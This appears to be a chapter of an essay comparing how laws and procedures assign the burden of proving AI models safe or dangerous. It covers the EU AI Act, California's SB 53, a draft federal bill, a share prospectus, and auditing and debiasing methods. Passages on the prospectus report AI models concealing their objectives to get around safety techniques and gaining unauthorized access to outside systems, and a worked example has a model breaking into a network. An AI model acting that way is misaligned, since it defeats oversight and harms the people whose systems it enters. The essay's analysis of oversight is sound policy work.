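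REACH, the EU's chemicals law, puts the burden of production on companies, which must supply data about their chemicals, but mostly leaves the burden of persuasion with governments. The EU's chemicals agency accepts registrations without deciding whether the chemical is safe, and it examines only some of them closely. In 2018 it asked for more information in about three-quarters of the files it examined, though it had picked many of them because it suspected gaps. A government that wants to restrict a registered chemical usually has to show that the risk is unacceptable. The exceptions are certain chemicals of very high concern, which companies can't use without applying for permission and making the case for it.

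### Making the accused prove it

British employers have to keep people safe "so far as is reasonably practicable", a test the courts explained in Edwards v National Coal Board, the case of the collapsed mine road. Under section 40 of the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, the prosecutor needs to show only that the employer exposed someone to a risk. The court then convicts unless the employer proves that it was not reasonably practicable to do more.

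This is unusual in criminal law. The Court of Appeal nevertheless held in *R v Davies* (2002) that section 40 was compatible with the presumption of innocence. It reasoned that employers choose to run a regulated business, that they know what precautions they took and why, and that the offense then carried only a fine. In *R v Chargot* (2008), where a load of soil had buried a worker when his dumper truck tipped over, the House of Lords held that the prosecution didn't have to identify what the employer should have done differently.

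Section 40 gives companies a reason to write down their safety reasoning even if no regulator asks to see it, because an employer that kept no record of the precautions it considered will struggle to defend itself. The section is less useful against catastrophes, since a trial comes after people have been exposed to the danger and a fine can't exceed what the company is able to pay. The act also lets an inspector order work to stop immediately if they think it risks serious injury, and the work normally stays stopped while the employer appeals.

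### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, but it bears the burden of proof. Unless it succeeds, it has to assess and reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

The EU AI Act doesn't define how much risk is acceptable. Most large developers rely on a July 2025 Code of Practice for this, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed but Meta did not. A developer that doesn't follow the code has to show that its own methods satisfy the law. Those that follow it describe levels of risk, decide in advance which levels they will accept, and allow a safety margin for error. Under an example framework from METR (2025), the developer compares its test results with these levels and checks its safeguards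 against the measured risk before going ahead with development, release or use. The developer also sends the AI Office, part of the European Commission, a report justifying its decision.

A developer can release a model without the AI Office approving its report. The developer also largely sets its own standard of proof, so it can choose a convenient one. But the Commission can now challenge that standard. On August 2, 2026, it gained the power to demand information, test models itself, restrict or withdraw them, and fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is more. It can fine a developer just for withholding information or refusing access, so developers can't avoid regulation by withholding evidence, as American chemical companies could.

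About three weeks later, the Commission used the mildest of these powers and asked companies about their safety practices. In an interview for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, said the companies reportedly included OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, says the act is enough to deal with autonomous AI agents. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, complains that the Commission enforces it too weakly and that companies don't do enough to keep control of their models.

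People harmed by an AI system face a separate burden of proof when they sue. In 2022 the Commission proposed a directive that would have let courts order developers to disclose evidence and, in some cases, presume a developer's fault had caused the harm. It withdrew the proposal in 2025. Another member of parliament, Brando Benifei, said on Jahangir's podcast that Europe needs to fill the gap. A new product liability directive, which EU countries must put into effect by December 9, 2026, fills part of it. It counts software as a product and lets a court presume a product was defective if its maker won't hand over relevant evidence. But only individuals can claim under it, so a company couldn't use it if an AI agent broke into its database.

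### California's "trust but verify"

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, and to publish a report with each new frontier model. They must also report serious incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and send it regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

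*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the idea behind the law. Companies hold most of the expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own precautions and disclose the supporting evidence, while public bodies check their claims. The paper presents this as a way out of the evidence dilemma, because the law produces evidence that later laws can use. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks. The New York legislature's original bill would also have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version left this out.

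So far, SB 53 relies more on trusting developers than on verifying their claims. It doesn't require an outside evaluation, and Ziosi and colleagues say that California still has to strengthen its ability to evaluate models and make sure it hears enough about serious incidents. The state also can't stop a release because the evidence of safety is weak. A developer that honestly reports a 20 percent chance of catastrophe has complied with the law. Publicity might stop the release, but journalists, customers and employees would then bear the burden of persuasion.

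### Anthropic's draft federal bill

The federal government has no settled rule. Developers let it test their models voluntarily and can withdraw whenever they like, as the think tank Third Way complains. Yet on June 12, 2026, the government used export controls to suspend worldwide access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, three days after its release. According to Third Way, the government had not found that Fable 5 was riskier than other models. The suspension came after another company found a way around the model's safeguards and told officials who had taken no part in the earlier testing.

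In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the bill would cover developers with $500 million in revenue and models above 10²⁵ calculations. *Anthropic's AI Bill* (Tech Times UK, 2026) describes how it would work. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess developers and their models. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment. The department could then seek a court order halting the model, for 45 days in Rijo's account. A federal judge in Washington, DC, would decide, according to *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let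 Washington block?* (The News International, 2026).

To win, the department would have to show a "foreseeable, imminent risk" that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control would kill or badly hurt over 50 people, or do over $1 billion in damage. The draft uses these thresholds to determine when the government may intervene, while SB 53 uses almost the same numbers to define a catastrophic risk and determine what a company has to disclose.

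The draft thus divides the burden much as REACH does. The company pays for the evidence, and the government bears the burden of persuasion. This avoids the worst feature of the American chemicals act, since the government could get tests without first having proof of danger. But the requirement that a danger be "imminent" could block government action, as the "least burdensome" requirement defeated the asbestos ban. A model that will probably help someone make a weapon in two years is dangerous, but a judge might well decide that the danger is not imminent.

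In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that Anthropic's draft bill could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. The draft would prevent other federal agencies from suspending a model under the framework and would override some state rules on disclosure, incident reports and outside evaluation. He also calls it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's draft is stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others, but not clearly better than passing nothing, given the state laws it would displace. An earlier bipartisan House draft would also have barred states from regulating AI development, for three years, while requiring large developers to disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal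 AI Regulatory Standard*.

A defender of Anthropic's draft could cite Fable 5 to argue that an official who can stop a model on a rival's tip, without meeting any standard of proof, can also stop one for political reasons, and that a judge would protect against this. This is a good argument for having a judge and a written standard, but it doesn't explain why the standard should be so high. Anthropic would also benefit from a high standard. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company said it would revise the draft after the criticism.

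The Future of Life Institute has asked Congress for a system closer to drug approval, in which the most advanced models would need licenses and developers would have to prove that a model is suitable for release.

### One model under three laws

Suppose the invented company has grown large enough for all of these laws to apply. It estimates a 3 percent chance that releasing its new model would lead to a billion-dollar cyberattack within a year. An outside evaluator puts the chance at 6 percent. The company's published limit is 4 percent.

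In Europe, the company sends the AI Office a report arguing that 3 percent is within its limit. When an outside evaluator disagrees, the company has to explain why its safety margin is large enough, but it can release the model without waiting for the AI Office to respond. If the AI Office agrees with the evaluator, it can demand better safeguards or restrict the model, but customers may have been using it for months by then.

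California law would let the company release the model as soon as it had published its report. If the report gave the company's estimate of 3 percent and concealed the evaluator's 6 percent, the attorney general could sue, but would have to prove that the report was misleading. The company would reply that it gave its own estimate in good faith, and even if it lost, it might pay less than it earned from the model in a day.

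Under Anthropic's draft, the outcome depends mostly on what "imminent" means. If the evaluator decides that a 6 percent chance within a year doesn't qualify, the Commerce Department may never hear of the risk. If the evaluator does report it, the department still has to convince a judge.

None of the three laws would keep the model off the market while the two estimates were being reconciled. An approval system like the FDA's would keep it off the market if the regulator adopted the 4 percent limit and believed the evaluator.

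A temporary halt should need less proof than a permanent ban because it costs less. Suppose a 45-day halt would cost $20 million if the model was safe, and would prevent the $1 billion loss if it wasn't. By the formula for the release threshold, the halt is worthwhile if the chance of danger is above 20/(20 + 1,000), or about 2 percent. Even the company's estimate is higher. If the company could fix only half of the problem in 45 days, the threshold would rise to 20/(20 + 500), or about 3.8 percent, and the decision would depend on which estimate the judge believed. A judge who read the draft as requiring danger to be more likely than not would refuse the halt in both cases.

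### The powers Britain lacks

Britain's AI Security Institute is one of the best-regarded public bodies for testing AI, but no law makes companies cooperate with it. In September 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee invited Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to give evidence. The committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) listed possible questions, including whether companies should decide for themselves if their models are powerful enough to need independent testing. A company making that decision would have a conflict of interest, because it has the most to lose from a test.

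The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's November report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), identifies ten gaps in British policy, three of which correspond to the standard of proof, the burden of proof and the default. Nobody has defined how much risk is acceptable, developers don't have to provide evidence of safety before release, and the government has no power to halt a model if the evidence is missing or bad. The committee says the government, answerable to Parliament, should ultimately decide which risks society accepts. It also notes that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee action when the public and company assessments of a model differ, as they do for the invented company and its evaluator.

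One of its proposals is a legal duty on AI developers to prevent harm. Parliament might make such a duty effective by adding an equivalent of section 40 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. A developer that had exposed people to a serious risk would then have to prove that it could not reasonably have done more. Without such a provision, prosecutors would have to work out from the outside what precautions the company had skipped.

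It would also matter who counts as responsible. The Joint Committee on Human Rights complains in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the businesses that use their systems. Those businesses often have fewer resources and are not in the best position to spot the risks. A hospital prosecuted over a faulty AI system would struggle to prove what its supplier could have done.

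British law has limited reach because most leading developers are American or Chinese. A London court can fine a foreign company that does business in Britain, but it can do little about a model whose weights are already on computers around the world. The committee wants stronger safeguards for such irreversible releases. Evidence before release matters most in these cases because no later order can reverse the release.

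### What a share prospectus has to disclose

Securities law also makes AI companies describe risks. When Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it had to file a prospectus with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Risks took up 93 of its 335 pages, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). SpaceX had spent 38 pages on them. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts the length of Anthropic's risk section at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta's.

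American securities law explains much of this. If a company's registration statement contains a material falsehood, or leaves out something investors needed to know, people who bought the shares can sue without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can escape liability, but they must prove that they investigated properly. An unnecessary warning, however, does a company very little harm. If leaving out a risk that later mattered would do 99 times as much harm to the company as including one that didn't, the company should mention anything with more than a 1 percent chance of mattering.

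A company has an incentive to avoid alarming statements in a safety report, because they can bring in regulators, worry customers and delay a launch. The company usually writes the report to explain why going ahead is acceptable. It has to disclose some bad news to be believed, but each additional admission makes its conclusion harder to defend.

Shortly before Anthropic's S-1 filing, the industry site The State of AI pointed out that the company had for years lost little by talking about extinction, because doing so set it apart from its rivals, but that its officers would now have to sign a legal document about it. Semafor, in *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026), wondered how the lawyers would word it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The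 company also wrote that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, partly by concealing their objectives or behavior, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result".

Two months earlier, Anthropic's risk report had rated the danger from misaligned models as low. Both documents can be correct, because the report covers models that existed in July while the prospectus also covers later ones, and the prospectus says only what "could" happen, which includes very unlikely events. But they give readers quite different impressions of the company. The report's argument depends on Anthropic noticing if its models misbehave, so it may stop holding if the company's measurements get worse, as the prospectus warns they may.

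The two documents also differ on the pace of research. In the August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had not yet doubled it. In the prospectus, the company says it "may not identify a significant acceleration" until after one has happened (quoted in Carpenter, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO statement*). Someone who read only the risk report might have thought the company could tell how much AI had sped up research.

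Prospectus warnings are still an unreliable guide to what a company believes, because lawyers may add them as a precaution. If 95 percent of companies facing a certain danger mentioned it in a prospectus, and 80 percent of companies not facing it did too, a warning would raise the estimated probability of the danger from 10 percent to only about 12 percent. Specific admissions are more informative because lawyers wouldn't invent them as a precaution. For example, Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems. It had little choice but to disclose this, since courts have held that a company can mislead investors by describing a danger as hypothetical when it has already occurred.

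A company also has to sell shares with its prospectus. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic played down the danger "quite a lot", mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. Carpenter mocks the same blandness. The law seems to have affected which risks Anthropic listed more than how strongly it described them. Nolan reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 percent. Investors would learn far more from a figure like that than from the word "could".

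A prospectus is also written only for investors, so deaths count only insofar as they affect the share price. Anthropic's warns that models might improve faster than its safety measures, and that this "could adversely affect our business". *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) argues that AI companies should have to write a second prospectus about the risks to everyone else. Anthropic does say, in a passage that matters to the public, that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. This is a serious problem for the proposal to let insurers estimate the losses.

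### Safety claims made to customers

Consumer-protection law covers what companies tell their users, and OpenAI faces suits under it over its safety claims. A state that sues under this law generally has to prove that a claim was misleading, but often doesn't have to prove that the company knew this.

Since 1972, federal regulators have treated an advertising claim as deceptive if the company had no reasonable basis for it when making it. A company that calls its chatbot safe for teenagers should therefore have the evidence beforehand, because the claim can be deceptive even if it turns out to be true.

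Requiring companies to back up their claims gives them a reason to test their products before praising them, but also a reason to say less about safety. California avoids this problem for catastrophic risks by requiring developers to publish a report and punishing them if it is misleading.

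## Procedures that hold both conclusions to the same test

Laws can make a company produce evidence, but its staff may still check the unwelcome evidence harder than the rest. Telling them to be fair doesn't help much, because most people who do this already think they are being fair. More specific procedures work better, though each can fail in its own way.

### Imagining the opposite result

In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) tried to remove the bias found in the capital punishment experiment five years earlier. They again showed supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies that disagreed about whether it deters crime. They gave some participants no further instructions and asked others to be as objective and unbiased as possible, like a judge or juror. They told the rest to ask themselves at each step whether they would have rated the study the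 same way if it had produced the opposite result.

Asking participants to be unbiased made no difference. They still favored the study they agreed with, and their views still became more extreme. Participants who imagined the opposite result showed neither effect. In a second experiment, people chose questions to learn about a stranger's personality. People tend to choose questions that almost anyone would answer in a way that fits the questioner's guess, such as asking a supposed extrovert how to liven up a party. Considering the opposite again helped more than an appeal to fairness.

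A similar method works on experts. *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (Mussweiler and Strack, 2000) reports an experiment in which German car mechanics and dealers estimated a used car's value after hearing someone else's figure. Those who heard a high figure gave estimates about 1,000 marks higher than those who heard a low one. When the experts first had to say what was wrong with the figure, the gap shrank to about 350 marks.

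The product team in the invented company could have asked whether it would have excluded the three runs with the readable password if the model had failed on them. It could also have asked whether it would have looked for a fault in the puzzle test if the model had solved all 40 puzzles. These questions are about the method, so the team can still find a surprising result harder to believe.

Listing alternatives to a conclusion can backfire when people try to list too many. In 2002 Lawrence Sanna and colleagues asked people to think of ways a historical war could have ended differently. Those asked for ten were more convinced that the actual outcome had been likely than those asked for two, apparently because they had struggled to think of ten. More basically, nobody can tell whether a person working alone has done the exercise honestly.

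### The reversal test

People may also prefer the way things are without having compared it with anything. In *The Reversal Test*, the philosophers Bostrom and Ord (2006) suggested a way to detect this, which is to ask anyone who thinks increasing some quantity would be bad whether reducing it would also be bad. Someone who says yes has to explain why the current level can't be improved. Few levels are better than those just above and below them, so it would be a coincidence if the current level were one of them. Bostrom and Ord's main example was human intelligence. LessWrong's *reversal test* uses lifespan, where the question is whether shorter lives would be good if longer ones would be bad.

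Suppose a company tests each model for four weeks, and its managers reject both eight weeks and two. Under the reversal test, they have to explain why four weeks is better than either. It would be a good answer that the slowest test takes four weeks, but not that the company has always taken that long.

Bostrom and Ord accept that people can often meet the challenge. Intelligence may have evolved to its current level for good reasons, or changing it may have drawbacks. To separate the drawbacks of changing from the merits of the new level, they imagine that a chemical in the water is about to lower everyone's intelligence, and that people offset this with a treatment that raises it by the same amount. When the chemical later disappears, people will become cleverer unless they do something to prevent it. Anyone who wouldn't prevent it can't think higher intelligence is bad in itself.

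The reversal test is useful only for quantities that can go up or down. If someone chose the current level by calculation, as with the 4 percent release threshold, opposing a move in either direction can be reasonable. The test also doesn't detect a preference for change. A product team that wants to cut testing to two weeks will pass it easily, because the team opposes a move in only one direction.

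### Rules written before the results

A team can also set its rules before testing, when it doesn't yet know which ones will suit it. It writes down what result would count as dangerous, what would make a run invalid and how it will handle unclear answers. For example, Anthropic could have decided before its staff survey to follow up on every answer.

Medicine has the most experience with such procedures. In 2015, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin reviewed large American trials of heart disease treatments. Researchers began to register their main outcome publicly in advance in 2000. Of the 30 trials published before then, 17 found a significant benefit, compared with two of the 25 published later. Registration may not explain the whole drop, since the easier discoveries may have come first and care for patients in the comparison groups was improving.

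Researchers also break their own rules. Ben Goldacre and colleagues checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals and found that only nine had correctly reported the planned outcomes. Someone therefore needs to compare each report with the plan made in advance. No plan can list every fault, so the rules should let a team correct an unexpected one, as long as the team looks for the same fault in every run and reports the result with and without the correction.

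### Rechecking good news as well as bad

For years, doctors mostly took prostate biopsies from men with high levels of a protein called PSA, so they had little idea how many cancers the PSA test missed. In 2004 Ian Thompson and colleagues reported biopsies of 2,950 men whose levels had never been above the usual cutoff, and 15 percent had cancer. Many of those cancers would never have harmed anyone, so the result doesn't mean that every man with a low reading needs a biopsy. But some of these men had to be biopsied for anyone to learn the test's error rate.

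The simplest rule for a testing team is to recheck the same share of welcome and unwelcome results, chosen at random. When alarms are rare, the team will probably want to recheck all of them. It can do this fairly if it also rechecks a random sample of the clean results and uses the errors it finds to estimate how many of all the clean results are wrong.

Suppose a team has 190 clean results and ten alarms. It rechecks the alarms, finds that four are false, and reports six dangerous results. If it also rechecks 38 of the clean results and finds two wrong, it should expect about ten errors among all 190, which brings its best estimate to 16 dangerous results. The sample is small, so the number of wrong clean results could be anywhere from two to about 34, but the team still knows more than it did when it had rechecked only the alarms.

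Rechecking results for and against safety at equal rates isn't always the best use of a limited budget, because the more harmful mistake deserves more checking. The team should therefore report how many results of each kind it rechecked.

### Hiding the outcome

An engineer who doesn't know whether a run succeeded can't scrutinize successes more harshly than failures. Physicists sometimes add a secret number to their data and remove it only after they have settled the analysis. In medicine, Asbjørn Hróbjartsson and colleagues compared assessors who knew which treatment patients had received with assessors in the same trials who didn't. Across 21 trials, the assessors who knew exaggerated the treatment's effect, measured by odds ratios, by an average of 36 percent.

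The invented company's team looked for exposed passwords only in the nine runs in which the model broke into the network. It excluded the three runs that had them, which lowered the success rate from 9 out of 40 (22.5 percent) to 6 out of 37 (16 percent). Suppose an engineer who saw only how each run was set up had checked all 40 and found the same fault in nine of the failed runs too. Excluding all 12 faulty runs leaves 6 successes out of 28, or 21 percent, so the fault has little effect on the success rate.

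Sometimes the evidence reveals the outcome, as the rats' damaged livers did in the dioxin study, and the log of a break-in may do the same. Hiding results can also be dangerous if a model does real harm during a test, so someone outside the analysis has to watch the runs and be able to stop them. Drug trials have separate monitoring committees for this purpose.

### Probabilities that someone can score

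A forecast such as "a 10 percent chance that outside testers will get past the filter within two weeks" can be scored, while "low risk" is too vague to turn out wrong. A common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the testers get past the filter, a forecast of 10 percent scores 0.81 and a forecast of 60 percent scores 0.16. A person who wants a good average score does best by stating the probability they believe.

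Weather forecasters, who get feedback every day, are well calibrated. When they give a 70 percent chance of rain, it rains about 70 percent of the time. In a forecasting tournament about world events, Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and colleagues found that less than an hour of training made people's forecasts roughly 10 percent more accurate.

Scoring is much less useful for rare disasters. If each release has a 4 percent chance of causing one, a company that claims the chance is 1 percent still has a 54 percent chance of getting through 15 releases without any. Scoring predictions about related events that happen sooner works better. The forecasters in the eight-week argument tried to do this by looking for questions that would have answers by 2030. Someone other than the forecaster should choose the questions, because forecasters could pick easy ones.

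### Who chooses and pays the auditor

All these procedures depend on a company's staff following them when nobody outside is watching. An outside auditor can check, but may have a motive to please the company. The best evidence on how much that motive matters comes from a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

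Gujarat made certain industrial plants hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the regulator. The auditors usually reported figures just below the legal limit. They reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate air pollution, but Duflo and colleagues measured the emissions again and found that 59 percent did. Even if every reported violation was real, about 56 percent of the plants with a clean report were over the limit, so a clean report was almost worthless as evidence.

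The researchers changed the auditing rules for about half of 473 plants. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent a second team to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate readings. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from selecting more honest auditors.

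The plants then cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much pollution varies between plants). Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator. Honest reports might have had much less effect if nobody could punish a plant for a bad one.

The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. But it does show that an auditor's fee can create a problem even when it doesn't depend on the result, because Gujarat's plants could hire a different auditor the next year. Anthropic's draft federal bill rules out only fees that depend on the result, so the same problem could remain if developers chose the evaluators.

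### METR inside Anthropic

In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "employee-like access" and compared them with the supervisors that some bank regulators place inside banks. The company announced on October 15 that it had begun with METR. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news report, says that six METR staff received company computers, desks and nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team, and that Anthropic can't veto publication of their risk analysis. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors. Evaluators can see that information and publish their conclusions.

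Removing the company's veto over publication is an important change. Anthropic could have stopped Jurkovic and colleagues from publishing their review of the misalignment argument. A company with a veto can treat reviews as the invented company treated its alarms. Suppose a reviewer backs the company 90 percent of the time when the risk is low and 30 percent of the time when it is high, so a favorable review has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favor of low risk. If the company can quietly ask three independent reviewers and publish only a favorable review, the ratio falls to about 1.5.

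METR worked under different terms for its November reports on the pace of AI research. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose the redactions and whether any finding depended heavily on the missing information. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

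That reason is plausible, since details of how a company trains its models would help its rivals, but readers can't check whether it applies to each redaction. METR also says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another competent team might have reached a different conclusion from it. Although these terms prevent a company from hiding an unwelcome verdict, the company can still make any verdict hard to check by redacting the evidence behind it.

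SE Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, a month before the October announcement, that METR is not independent. Gyges points to METR's own statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR takes no cash from the companies but accepts free use of their models, which is worth a lot of money. Some of its funding has come through organizations whose main donors invest in Anthropic. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time, and METR can't punish anyone, as a bank supervisor can.

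METR's size matters less for a narrow question than for general supervision. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff did the November assessment over 11 weeks, with about 15 interviews. METR had raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August, so it could probably buy much of the access it now gets free. The amount doesn't show whether its donors have an interest in the results.

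METR's record is a better defense. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's conclusion that Anthropic's public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". METR published this conclusion just before the company's share offering. But it agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had in July was low. METR acknowledges that its wish to stay on good terms with the companies affected how it designed its spring study and some of its judgments. Its criticisms therefore deserve more weight than its agreement, because they go against its own interests.

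Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, argues that outsiders will have to trust that evaluators aren't lying, but that evaluators should publish enough evidence for readers to reach their own conclusions. This would make readers less reliant on an evaluator's independence and expose evaluators who are too friendly. METR's November assessment falls short of that standard, mostly because of Anthropic's redactions.

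The Gujarat experiment suggests what else is missing:

| | Gujarat's new system | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator | Researchers, at random | Anthropic |
| Who pays | A central fund | Donors, with free model use from Anthropic |
| Who checks the evaluator's work | A second team that repeats measurements | Readers, from a redacted report |
| Who can act on a bad result | The state regulator | Mainly Anthropic |

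A second evaluator with the same access could repeat part of METR's work without making any secrets public. This would be difficult because researchers have no agreed way to measure misalignment. But if two teams reached different conclusions from the same records, readers would at least learn how much those conclusions depended on judgment.

### A protocol for one release decision

The hypothetical company could combine these procedures when it next decides whether to release a model. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 10 percent of such models are dangerous, and that each run of its test clears 90 percent of safe models and 20 percent of dangerous ones.

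1. Before testing, the board records that a false clearance would be 24 times as bad as a false alarm, which sets the threshold at 4 percent. By default, the supervised trial continues.
2. The testing team commits to three valid runs, whatever the early ones show, and writes down what would make a run invalid.
3. An engineer who can't see the outcomes checks all three runs for faults and replaces any invalid ones. Someone else watches for emergencies.
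4. An evaluator whom the product team didn't choose examines the same records and writes down a probability of danger before seeing the company's.
5. The board combines the two estimates by a rule it chose in advance, such as taking the average. Always taking the higher one would add caution that the threshold already includes.
6. The company records both estimates, along with predictions about the next few months that someone else can score.

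If the runs are independent and the evaluator agrees with the company's figures, the board can work out its answer to every possible result before the first run:

| Alarms in three runs | Chance that the model is dangerous | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | Release |
| 1 | 4.2% | Continue the trial |
| 2 | 61% | Continue the trial |
| 3 | 98% | Continue the trial |

A single alarm in the three runs puts the chance just over the limit, and this is when the product team will most want to find fault with the alarm. A majority vote would have released the model. Under the written rule, the trial continues, and the team can run a different kind of test if it agrees beforehand to count the result whether or not it favors release.
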